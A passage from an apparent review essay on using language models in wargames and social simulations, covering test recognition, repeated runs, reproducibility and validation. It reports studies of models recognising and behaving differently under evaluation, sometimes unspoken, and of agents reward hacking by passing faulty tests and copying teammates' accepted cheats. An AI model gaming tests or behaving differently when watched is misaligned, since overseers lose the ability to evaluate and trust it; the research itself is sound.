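Li and colleagues showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The rates ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that larger models are also better at recognizing tests.

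These models were asked directly about tests. How often models mention a test unprompted depends heavily on the task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models did so less than 5% of the time in every condition. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues found rates as high as 52% in some tests with harmful requests.

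A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models and found a signal in each that distinguished test questions from ordinary chats better than chance. Yet at least 94% of the models' answers gave no sign of awareness. Test questions also differ from chats in style, so the signal may partly reflect style rather than recognition.

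More recent models provide similar evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always mention it. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did.

Some evaluators have already withheld results or declined to draw conclusions because a model said it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it did not publish full results from scenarios in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could commit blackmail or attempt murder because the model often said it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

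It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker from Apollo Research described an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

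Feng and colleagues offer another explanation. They fixed 5,000 neurons in an open model, QwQ-32B, at the activity level those neurons usually have when the model is not discussing a test. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell in answers that would not have mentioned a test, and the loss of statements about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the overall drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from a signal to refuse that the same neurons carried. An experiment that suppresses a model's recognition of tests may therefore also suppress good behaviour directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which a model's statements that it was in a test had little effect on what it did.

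The effect also depends on what the model takes the test to be about. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described them as tests of its ability than when it described them as tests of its limits. If crisis games work similarly, an AI player that takes the game to be a test of strategic skill might escalate more than one that suspects a safety test.

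Organisers can remove obvious clues that an exercise is a simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), AI agents running a simulated habitat noticed equipment readings of zero, clocks that started at zero and placeholder names for the crew. After the researchers corrected these and other flaws, the agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports. The researchers concede that this does not prove the agents believed it was real.

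Adding realistic detail to a scenario may not stop a model from recognising it as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario, and that removing instructions about the model's own thinking eliminated its awareness of being evaluated. In real use, a model is more likely to be asked to summarise overnight cables and suggest a reply than to serve as president, so the cable task would probably make a better test.

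### Do better models make worse stand-ins?

People forget things, make mistakes and act on incomplete information. A model that remembers more and makes fewer mistakes may therefore be worse at imitating them. For example, *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports that researchers could instruct o3 to approach the best possible play, but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to imitate a human novice.

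The study of security and privacy supports this argument. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61, while the larger GPT-4.1 scored 50. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also beat the larger Flash, by 64 to 58. However, newer OpenAI models did slightly better than older ones, and the best and worst of the 12 models were only 13 points apart.

In SimBench, by contrast, larger models generally predicted people's answers better, and ten of the 45 models did worse than assuming an even split. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. SimBench had tuned models estimate how a group would answer, which rewards knowledge about people, while the security study had each player answer as one person. A large model might predict a group's answers well but play its individual members badly. SimBench also included very small models, whose failures did not come from being too capable.

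The evidence against extra reasoning is more consistent. More reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SimBench score from 40.8 to 39.5 and GPT-5's score in the security study from 60.0 to 59.1. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found little or no consistent gain when Qwen3 models reasoned before predicting users' behaviour. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites work in which reasoning made models' negotiating more varied but no closer to human behaviour. In the games study, however, reasoning models' judgements of games were closer to people's, although judging a game is different from playing it like a novice.

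Longer reasoning does not remove every human weakness from models. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared models with 50 people and found that longer reasoning brought models up to or above the human level at drawing conclusions from evidence, but not at deciding what evidence to collect. A model standing in for a crisis manager might therefore analyse a report better than she would, but fail to ask for another report that she would have wanted.

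*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models were more reliable when they could respond directly to a payoff than when they had to interpret other players' signals. Success in a simple market is therefore weak evidence that a model can imitate a diplomat reading an ambiguous message. Organisers should choose a model to stand in for a human player by comparing its behaviour with that of people in a similar role, not by its general ability.

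### Which biases matter for which use?

| Bias | When the model plays itself | When it stands in for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Low variety | A real risk if many copies act together | Too few unusual people |
| Agreeableness | A real risk if agents check one another's work | Too little dissent |
| Weak response to personas | Matters only if the deployed system uses a persona | Different people act alike |
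| Sensitivity to wording | A real risk, because users phrase requests differently | Results depend on the organiser's phrasing |
| Hindsight | Makes the system look better prepared for new crises than it is | Pulls players towards the known ending |
| Cultural slant | A real risk if the system advises on other societies | Misrepresents some groups more than others |
| Test recognition | May hide how the system would act in real use | Adds an influence that may differ from its effect on people |

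The crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulated market show that uniform behaviour can be a real danger as well as a failure to imitate people, because real AI traders running on the same model could also sell all at once. Adding artificial variety might make the simulation a better model of human investors, but it would hide this danger. A system's failure to imitate a tired or forgetful official matters only if it will have to play one.

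A model recognising that it is being tested is a more serious problem when it plays itself than when it stands in for people, because the organisers want to know what it would do in real use. People at a tabletop exercise also know that the crisis is not real, and they may behave more carefully because colleagues are watching. A model that stands in for them should reproduce that effect if the aim is to predict the exercise, but not if it is to predict a real emergency.

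## What do repeated runs show, and can the results be reproduced?

Organisers often run a human exercise only once or twice, and they cannot reset the players. Once the six officials at the port have heard that the malware never reached the cranes, they can't replay that morning as if they didn't know. The organisers could invite six new officials, but if the new group chose differently, it would be hard to tell whether the people or a change to the scenario was responsible. An AI player starts each run with no memory of the last one unless the program supplies it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) call language models particularly useful for wargaming because planners can run many more games than with people alone.

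The extra runs matter most for uncommon failures. If a failure occurs in a share p of games, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that the failure does not occur in a single run, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that it does not occur in any of n runs.

| Failure occurs in | 2 runs | 10 runs | 80 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of games | 36% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
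| 5% of games | 9.75% | 40% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of games | 2% | 10% | 55% | 95% |

Two runs would usually miss a failure that occurs in one game out of 20, while 80 runs would almost certainly find it. But 80 runs without a failure don't prove that it never happens, because a failure with a true rate of 3.7% would still have a 5% chance of not appearing in any of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 trials to keep the chance of missing a failure that occurs 1% of the time below 5%. For a failure that occurs in one game per thousand, the same standard requires about 3,000 trials.

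For very rare failures, Kaur recommends a more revealing test over a longer one. Suppose a scenario would make an unsafe system fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. One run without a failure would then be as strong evidence that a system is safe as about 4,400 answers without a failure in a test where the unsafe system fails once in 1,000 tries and the safe one once in 2,000. But designing such a scenario requires knowing what provokes the failure, which for GPT-5.2 in Payne's tournament may have been a deadline.

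### Eighty runs of one model

Running one scenario 80 times with the same model gives 80 independent observations of how that model plays it. The runs provide much less evidence about how AI models in general, or officials, would play it, because they all reflect the same model's tendencies.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this, which Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys. If m players have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average answer is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. The effective number of players is therefore

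m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Ten players with a correlation (r) of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent players. A hundred count as about 1.98, and adding more can never raise the count above 1/r, which is 2.

Measured correlations can be higher than that. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Using different models helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that 30 copies of a small model debating difficult exam questions produced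 no more varied answers than one copy. Of the changes they tried, only mixing model families raised this limit.

None of these studies used a crisis game. The nine judges made correlated errors, so their agreement wasn't just a result of being right, as agreement on an exam question can be. A simulation with three models should probably count as fewer than three independent samples of how AI systems behave, even after hundreds of runs.

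Results from human groups are correlated too, since officials from one government have similar training and read the same briefings. But a new group can still notice something new, as one of RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups did with the threat to telecommunications. If a quarter of all groups would notice that threat, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four groups would.

### Players in the same run

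Players who read one another's messages are also hard to count as independent samples. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) created groups of eight copies of one model, identical except for their private briefings. Some groups talked for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget, and others did not talk. Each copy took a ten-question personality test twice. Answers shifted by about 0.18 points more per trait, on a five-point scale, in the groups that talked than in those that did not, although the test had nothing to do with budgets.

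Much of that shift did not require conversation. Copies that spent the same number of steps writing only to themselves changed almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. A shift in the answers is also different from a correlation between players, which Zheng and colleagues measured directly and found to range from −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, eight players provide about as much information as four independent ones.

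Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each group of interacting players as one observation. This is stricter than their measurements require but a sensible default when nobody has measured the correlation. In *Agent Bazaar*, for example, firms went bankrupt largely because of one another's price cuts, so 15 firms in three runs are closer to three observations than to 15.

### Same crisis, different advice

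In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested how much a model's advice varies when the prompt stays the same. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Taiwan Strait scenario from Lamparth's earlier study and asked for recommendations in free text. In each of 20 simulations per model, they collected 20 answers and compared every pair.

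Their score runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. They calibrated it by altering other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37, so they treated scores of 0.25 or more as real differences. All five models gave answers that differed by more than rewording could explain. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defence systems and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against militia boats.

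Part of this variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Lowering it from the default of 1.0 to 0.2 made the answers more alike, but they still differed in substance. Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. This produced about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2 for most models, and much less than the default. The effect of rewording sounds larger in their abstract. Larger changes to the prompt, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, had more effect, but a model that gives different advice about a different crisis is not necessarily inconsistent.

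The five models are now old, and the study did not measure how much human advisers would have disagreed. Inconsistent advice is a problem if a real headquarters might consult the system, because asking the same question twice could produce different plans. When a model stands in for officials, some variation is realistic, but the model could still vary more or less than real officials would.

Temperature can also change the average result. Elbaum and Panter partly repeated Rivera's game with a small open model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 at a temperature of 1.0 to 3.33 near zero. Asking players to write private thoughts about de-escalation, which added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, reduced it to 2.76. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but one model in one scenario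 is weak evidence for that. The temperature effect also means that a researcher who lowers the temperature to get repeatable results may hide the rare failures that the repeated runs were supposed to find.

### A 76-point difference from formatting

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a precise result that depends on an arbitrary choice. Pairs of GPT-5.2 players played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Every player's prompt described a strategic, payoff-maximising persona, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Players with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than players with the paragraph.

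Ye and colleagues ran each version 30 times, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. A researcher who used only the paragraph version could have run it 3,000 times, reported a precise estimate of how often these players cooperate, and still missed the effect of the format. The same change of format made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so checking the result with DeepSeek alone would have wrongly suggested that format hardly matters.

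Some choices had little effect, and nobody could have reliably predicted which ones would matter. Presenting the history of the game differently usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, the length of the agents' memory made no significant difference to how much they kept to their own side, but they did so more when shown ten posts at a time instead of five.

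Researchers with a fixed number of runs can improve their chance of seeing a failure by spreading the runs across several wordings of a prompt. Suppose a failure occurs in 10% of runs with half of all reasonable wordings and never with the other half. A team that picks one wording and runs it 80 times has a 50% chance of never seeing the failure. A team that tries eight wordings, with ten runs each, has a 96% chance of seeing it.

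Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a simulation before drawing conclusions from it. They would first state the claim and list the choices that could affect it. Some choices change the simulated situation, such as the model, the players' memory or who can talk to whom, while others change only its presentation, such as the format, wording or order of the instructions. The researchers would decide in advance which alternatives to try and how to judge whether the claim still holds, then report the results and narrow the claim if necessary. For example, a result that changes with the size of a social media feed may hold only for some platforms, while one that changes when a list is rewritten as a paragraph probably reflects the prompt more than society.

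The obvious objection to an audit is the number of runs it needs. Three formats, two orders of the options, two wordings and three models already make 36 versions, or 1,080 runs at 30 each. Ye and colleagues reply that an exploratory study needs only a light audit, while one that recommends a policy needs a thorough one. They add that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim. Another objection is that models are not people, so no audit can turn their behaviour into evidence about humans. Ye and colleagues accept that even a result that survives an audit is weaker than evidence from human subjects. An audit that can expose fragile results still cannot detect an error that all the models share.

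### Twenty thousand agents and a written plan

Because simulations are easy to rerun, researchers may also be tempted to keep adjusting one until something striking happens. If each variation has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result by luck, 20 variations have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering a study, which means recording the design and planned analysis before collecting data.

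Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this for 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Each plan fixed the number of agents, the main outcome and a range for the expected result. The agents played themselves and had to solve programming problems that each included a wrong test, which correct code would always fail. Under the rules, they were not to tailor their code to the tests and had to report any task they could not complete.

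Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat there that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly helped. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Repeating the test of lone agents thousands of times would have measured their cheating rate more precisely, but it would not have shown how often agents cheat after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

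Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The overall share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when honest agents said nothing, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings.

The total of 20,111 agents overstates the breadth of the evidence. Vaid counts an agent again in every round, so the 9,167 agents counted in the networks are about 2,300 distinct agents. These agents also influenced one another, so by Zheng and colleagues' rule they amount to 12 observations, one per network. When networks worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. Judging by the numbers, four of the 12 networks worked on that problem, so cheating spread only in the other eight, which all worked on a single problem.

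The experiments with planted records are stronger evidence of cause and effect, because separate agents saw the same cheat and Vaid changed only one thing, such as the cheat's label. But about 80% of the agents were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that a study by Hu (not the Hu behind SimBench) found an earlier Claude model far more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats, so the difference between models may not hold for other versions or tasks. Vaid kept the plans in the project's repository and intends to release them with the published article, which would let others check them.

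### Rerunning a model that no longer exists

Most researchers use AI models controlled by a company that may change or withdraw them, so they may not be able to repeat an experiment with the same model. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 20,575 papers on language technology that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 72% of the papers had used at least one version that its developer had marked for retirement, and 34% had used at least one that its developer had already shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of these models gave an exact version, so in many cases a reader can't tell which version was used.

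For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight models on a commercial service, which dropped four of them within ten weeks. Even before the withdrawals, the ranking of the models was unstable. When Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts, the worst model stayed last 99% of the time, but the top model stayed first only 68% of the time, and the middle four each kept their place between 27% and 48% of the time. Rankings of AI players based on a few games each deserve at least as much suspicion.

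Crisis and market simulations face the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists December 2026 as the retirement date for the original GPT-5, one of the players in Chupilkin's games in May. A model can also change during a study. In one of Zheng and colleagues' additional comparisons, the groups that talked used a DeepSeek model under one name, and the groups that didn't talk used it under another. Nobody recorded the exact versions, so part of the difference between the groups may come from their using different models.

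Keeping the model available would not be enough to make results reproducible. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Thirteen failed because the code or data were incomplete or would not run. Of the other five, none reproduced fully, and two gave partly similar results.

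Dong and colleagues want every paper to state the exact model version, how the researchers accessed it, whether it is due for retirement, what it cost and how others could check the work once the model is unavailable. Sarkar would add the date of the test and the raw outputs. Losing access is less of a risk with models whose weights can be downloaded. Anyone with a copy of the Mistral model that Elbaum and Panter used can run their game again, though the answers may differ.

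Losing access to an old model matters less when the exercise studies the model's own behavior, because nobody can deploy a system that no longer exists. It is then more useful to test whether its successor fails in the same way. When a model stands in for people, each new version needs a fresh comparison with a human baseline, because it may imitate them differently.

Some findings recur even when the models change. Elbaum and Panter's Mistral players escalated in every version of the game, like Rivera's five models and the 12 later ones covered in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The exact scores will not recur, but the tendency to escalate has appeared in all 18 models. However, Elbaum and Panter kept Rivera's menu of actions, and League and Dawson's few runs without a menu or assigned goals avoided war, so the shared design may partly explain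 the agreement.

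## When is a simulated failure evidence about the real world?

A failure can recur in every rerun of a game without occurring in the real world. For example, the model that played the port director paid the ransom in 40 of 50 runs. An official might conclude from this that the model can pay too hastily, that AI systems running real ports will do so, or that human directors would. The result is strong evidence for the first conclusion but, on its own, very weak evidence for the other two.

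### What each claim needs

One run is enough to show that a model can fail in a certain way, provided the failure came from the model's own decision. This can be hard to establish because an overloaded server or a bug in the game can also produce what looks like a bad decision. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) examines games in which players hide information from one another, and separates failures caused by weak evidence from those caused by the player misusing good evidence or by overloaded servers. In one case, a controlled test with many simultaneous requests ruled out overloading.

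A claim about deployed systems needs much more. Researchers need to match the real system's set-up and know how often the conditions that provoke the failure occur in practice. Suppose a model pays hastily in 40% of crises with a deadline and 1% of those without. If half the test runs have a deadline, the model fails in about 20% of them. If only 2% of real incidents have one, the model would fail in 1.8% of real incidents. And if a bank employee must approve each payment and stops nine in ten of the hasty ones, fewer than 0.2% of incidents at the port would end in a hasty payment, about a hundredth of the rate in the test.

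A claim about people needs a comparison with human players, preferably ones who resemble the officials in question. In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by language models as wargaming, which they define as a method for studying human thinking. They accept that such games can help researchers understand the models. Their objection means researchers can't assume that a model chooses as people do, but they can still test whether it does. If a model has matched people in one kind of game, it may be reasonable to use it for a slightly different version of that game.

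### How researchers check their simulations

Many researchers do not get as far as a human baseline. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on social simulations with language models and found that 15 relied only on subjective judgement, such as whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. They classify checks by whether they use judgement or measurement, and by whether they look only at the simulation or compare it with something outside it. For the port exercise, the four kinds might be:

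| | Judgement | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the simulation | Read the log for implausible moves | Change one setting and measure the effect |
| Against the outside world | Ask a port director whether the play seems realistic | Compare the choices with those of human teams |

Believability is an especially weak test for a language model because the model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice. For example, the simulated townspeople who packed their photographs and all obeyed the evacuation order would have seemed believable.

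Larooij and Törnberg point out that several different mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern, so a simulation can match real data for the wrong reasons. Older simulations that used simple written rules already had this problem. Their designers could adjust so many settings that they could fit nearly any data, and some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs.

Larooij and Törnberg use a standard called operational validity, under which a simulation's output must be accurate enough for a particular purpose and range of situations. The simulated graduation ceremony, for example, may have met that standard for a routine exit but not for a bomb threat.

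Dave and colleagues offer a more careful example in their simulation of the AI industry. They asked what happens to benchmarks, the standard tests used to rank AI models, when evaluators keep the questions private so that developers cannot train for them. In the runs with language models, the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three.

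Dave and colleagues' validation protocol has two parts. In the first, they check whether the simulation is a reasonable laboratory. They label each major assumption "calibrated", "anchored" or "stipulated", so readers can see which have some outside support and which the designers chose. In the second, they check whether the particular finding holds when the simulation changes. When they replaced the language models with written rules, the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. They also tried two other language models, with three runs each. Finally, they made the tests private without changing which skills the tests rewarded. The consistent pattern disappeared, which suggests that the change in rewarded skills had caused the pattern.

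These checks do not rule out error. The rule-based and language-model runs used the same scoring code, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in it. When Dave and colleagues added a different kind of benchmark at the start, two of the three gaps reported as widening never widened in the rule-based runs. The best kind of evidence would be a correct prediction of new real-world data. They rank their own below that and present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. This use is legitimate and requires no claim about how real companies will behave.

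### A race that a model could explain but not follow

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, add a check that most studies of AI players leave out, which is whether the player understands the game. Two companies race to develop AI. In each round, both choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5. They also earn a payoff in every round:

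| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The leading company then wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tie. The winner, or both companies after a tie, may then suffer a setback that wipes out the prize and everything else they have earned. The loser faces no such risk and keeps what it earned in the rounds.

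The chance of a setback is the maximum risk, which Pham and colleagues set at 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. For a company that wins outright, the expected payoff is therefore

(1 − p × u/T) × (E + 100)

Here p is the maximum risk, u is the number of Unsafe rounds, T is the total number of rounds and E is what the company earned in them.

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A company that always chooses Unsafe earns 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 in the rounds and wins the prize, for a total of 121.6. At a maximum risk of 10% it keeps this with a probability of 0.9, so the plan is worth about 109. At 90% it keeps it with a probability of only 0.1, so the plan is worth about 12. The same method gives the value of two other plans:

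| Plan against a rival that always chooses Safe | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win, because it puts the company permanently half a step ahead. The payoffs would be different if the rival retaliated, but this one doesn't, and always choosing Safe against it gives up a lot of money at every level of risk. A player that always chooses Safe may be cautious or may be bad at arithmetic, and its choices alone don't show which.

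Pham and colleagues therefore audit a simulation at four levels:

1. The program must apply the rules of the game correctly.
2. The player must be able to recall the rules, work out the current state of the race, update it and calculate the result.
3. The player's choices must stay stable when the wording or the answer labels change but the game does not.
4. The researchers compare play that has passed these checks with human play.

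A test of understanding used 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race in only 37% of cases, updated it correctly in 22% and calculated an expected payoff correctly in 17%. Showing the model a verified calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 76%.

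Qwen's play also depended on labels and stories that should not have mattered. Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told the game through several stories. Six of the stories led to different play from a plain description of the game when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The letters did not vary independently of the repeat runs, so this comparison is less reliable than the test of understanding. In one version, about a technology race, Qwen chose Safe every time at all three levels of risk, so someone who saw only those choices might have concluded that the model was very responsible.

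The audit supports the claim that Qwen can lose track of a game it can describe, which would matter if it were used in a long negotiation. It does not show that Qwen is cautious or reckless, because choices made without tracking who is ahead do not reflect the risks of staying behind. Frontier models from late 2026 would probably pass the arithmetic easily. But Pham and colleagues, who recommend this test, report it only for Qwen and not for the seven newer models whose play they compare with people's.

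### The right average from the wrong play

The human data come from an experiment by Domingos and Han, in which people played the same two-player race. Pham and colleagues compared 340 of these players with 60 plays by each of the seven models. They also measured how much the rival's last move helped predict a player's next choice, as a share of all the factors they considered.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
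|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe at almost the same average rate as people, but it hardly responded to its rival's move, the strongest influence on people's choices. Sonnet responded to the rival's move about as strongly as people did, yet chose Unsafe less than half as often. The three Gemini models chose Unsafe between 73% and 83% of the time.

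Opus's 43% is misleading because it suggests that Opus was reciprocating its rival's moves. Opus chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival, a copy of the same model, did the same, so the rival's last move mostly reflected the level of risk.

People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the plays into 11 common patterns, and the human players produced all 11. Every play by Opus fell into one of two patterns, each of which began with both companies choosing Safe.

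The personality results are the clearest evidence against using persona prompts to imitate people. The human players had taken a test of risk tolerance with real money at stake, and their scores barely correlated with how often they chose Unsafe (−0.015). When a prompt described the model's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An organiser who copied people's risk scores into the prompts would therefore create a large effect that the people did not show.

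Even a perfect match would have supported only a claim about people playing this game. Pham and colleagues note that the game leaves out regulation, communication between companies and harm to the public, all of which would influence a real race.

### When a model is also the referee

Unlike a player's mistake, which appears in the log as a bad move, an adjudicator's mistake becomes a fact that everyone else responds to. If the model adjudicating the port exercise wrongly rules that malware has reached the cranes, six players may sensibly close the port, and a researcher may record six overreactions. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist, calls adjudicators "dominant players" for this reason.

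Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much such rulings vary by having different referees rule again on 378 actions from nine games of an exercise, keeping the original dice rolls. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The written rules required 9 and added a bonus of 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, required 12 and added no bonus, so the action failed.

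Epstein then asked the same models to rule a second time. When they could only adjust a target set by the rules, Claude Opus 5 changed 2.9% of outcomes and Gemini changed 6.1%. When they set the target themselves, Opus changed 15.9% and Gemini 13.5%. In a game of 42 actions, Opus would therefore change about one outcome under the first method and almost seven under the second. Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than asking the same model again, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference.

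A panel of four models changed 40 of the outcomes that the written rules had produced. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successful actions rose by only eight. The usual check, which compares total successes, would have missed most of these changes. The panel's members could also report uncertainty, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Whether the changes matter depends on how many rulings support a finding. In six of the exercise's nine games, a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work. That finding rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it held ranged from six to nine with different referees. With Gemini under the stricter method, it held in eight games the first time and six the second. Another finding, that the authorities would set a condition for releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings. It held in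 all nine games with every referee, except for one game in one of the repeats. Epstein recommends publishing the number of rulings behind each conclusion, which takes almost no work because the logs already contain it.

Consistent rulings can still be wrong. The written rules were consistent, but they gave actions an average 74% chance of success, while the players had claimed only 58.5%. The rules added a bonus when a player listed more arguments for an action than against it, so a player could improve the odds by listing more arguments in favor. Epstein had no human referees for comparison and does not claim to know which rulings were right. His players also followed a script, so he could not measure how changing one ruling would affect later moves.

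The risk grows when models do several jobs in the same exercise. An article from the CIA (2025) describes Snow Globe as bringing AI into the design, play, adjudication and analysis of wargames. If one model wrote the port scenario, played the officials, judged their moves and summarised the lessons, a possibility the model tends to leave out would probably be missing from all four stages. Epstein also cites research showing that models tend to favour text they wrote, which is a reason not to let a model judge its own play.

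*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Riedl and Matlin, 2026) lists five failure modes of wargames that use language models: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication and failure of strategic imagination. Other studies contain likely examples of several of these. In the Taiwan game, pacifists and sociopaths made much the same choices, which looks like role collapse. GPT-4's failure to suggest naval escorts looks like a lack of strategic imagination. In Payne's tournament, a written accident rule turned limited strikes into all-out war. A model acting as referee could escalate a crisis in the same way, but without a rule that readers could inspect. Decision laundering is harder to see in a log because it might happen only afterwards, when an official presents her own preference as the simulation's result.

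Riedl and Matlin argue that no such wargame should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Until one exists, they would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions.

Their demand is reasonable for a result that nobody can check another way, such as a forecast that an adversary will back down. It seems too strict for suggestions that people can easily check, such as the shortage of ramps that the planners noticed in WhatIf.

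### Did any exercise anticipate the incidents of 2026?

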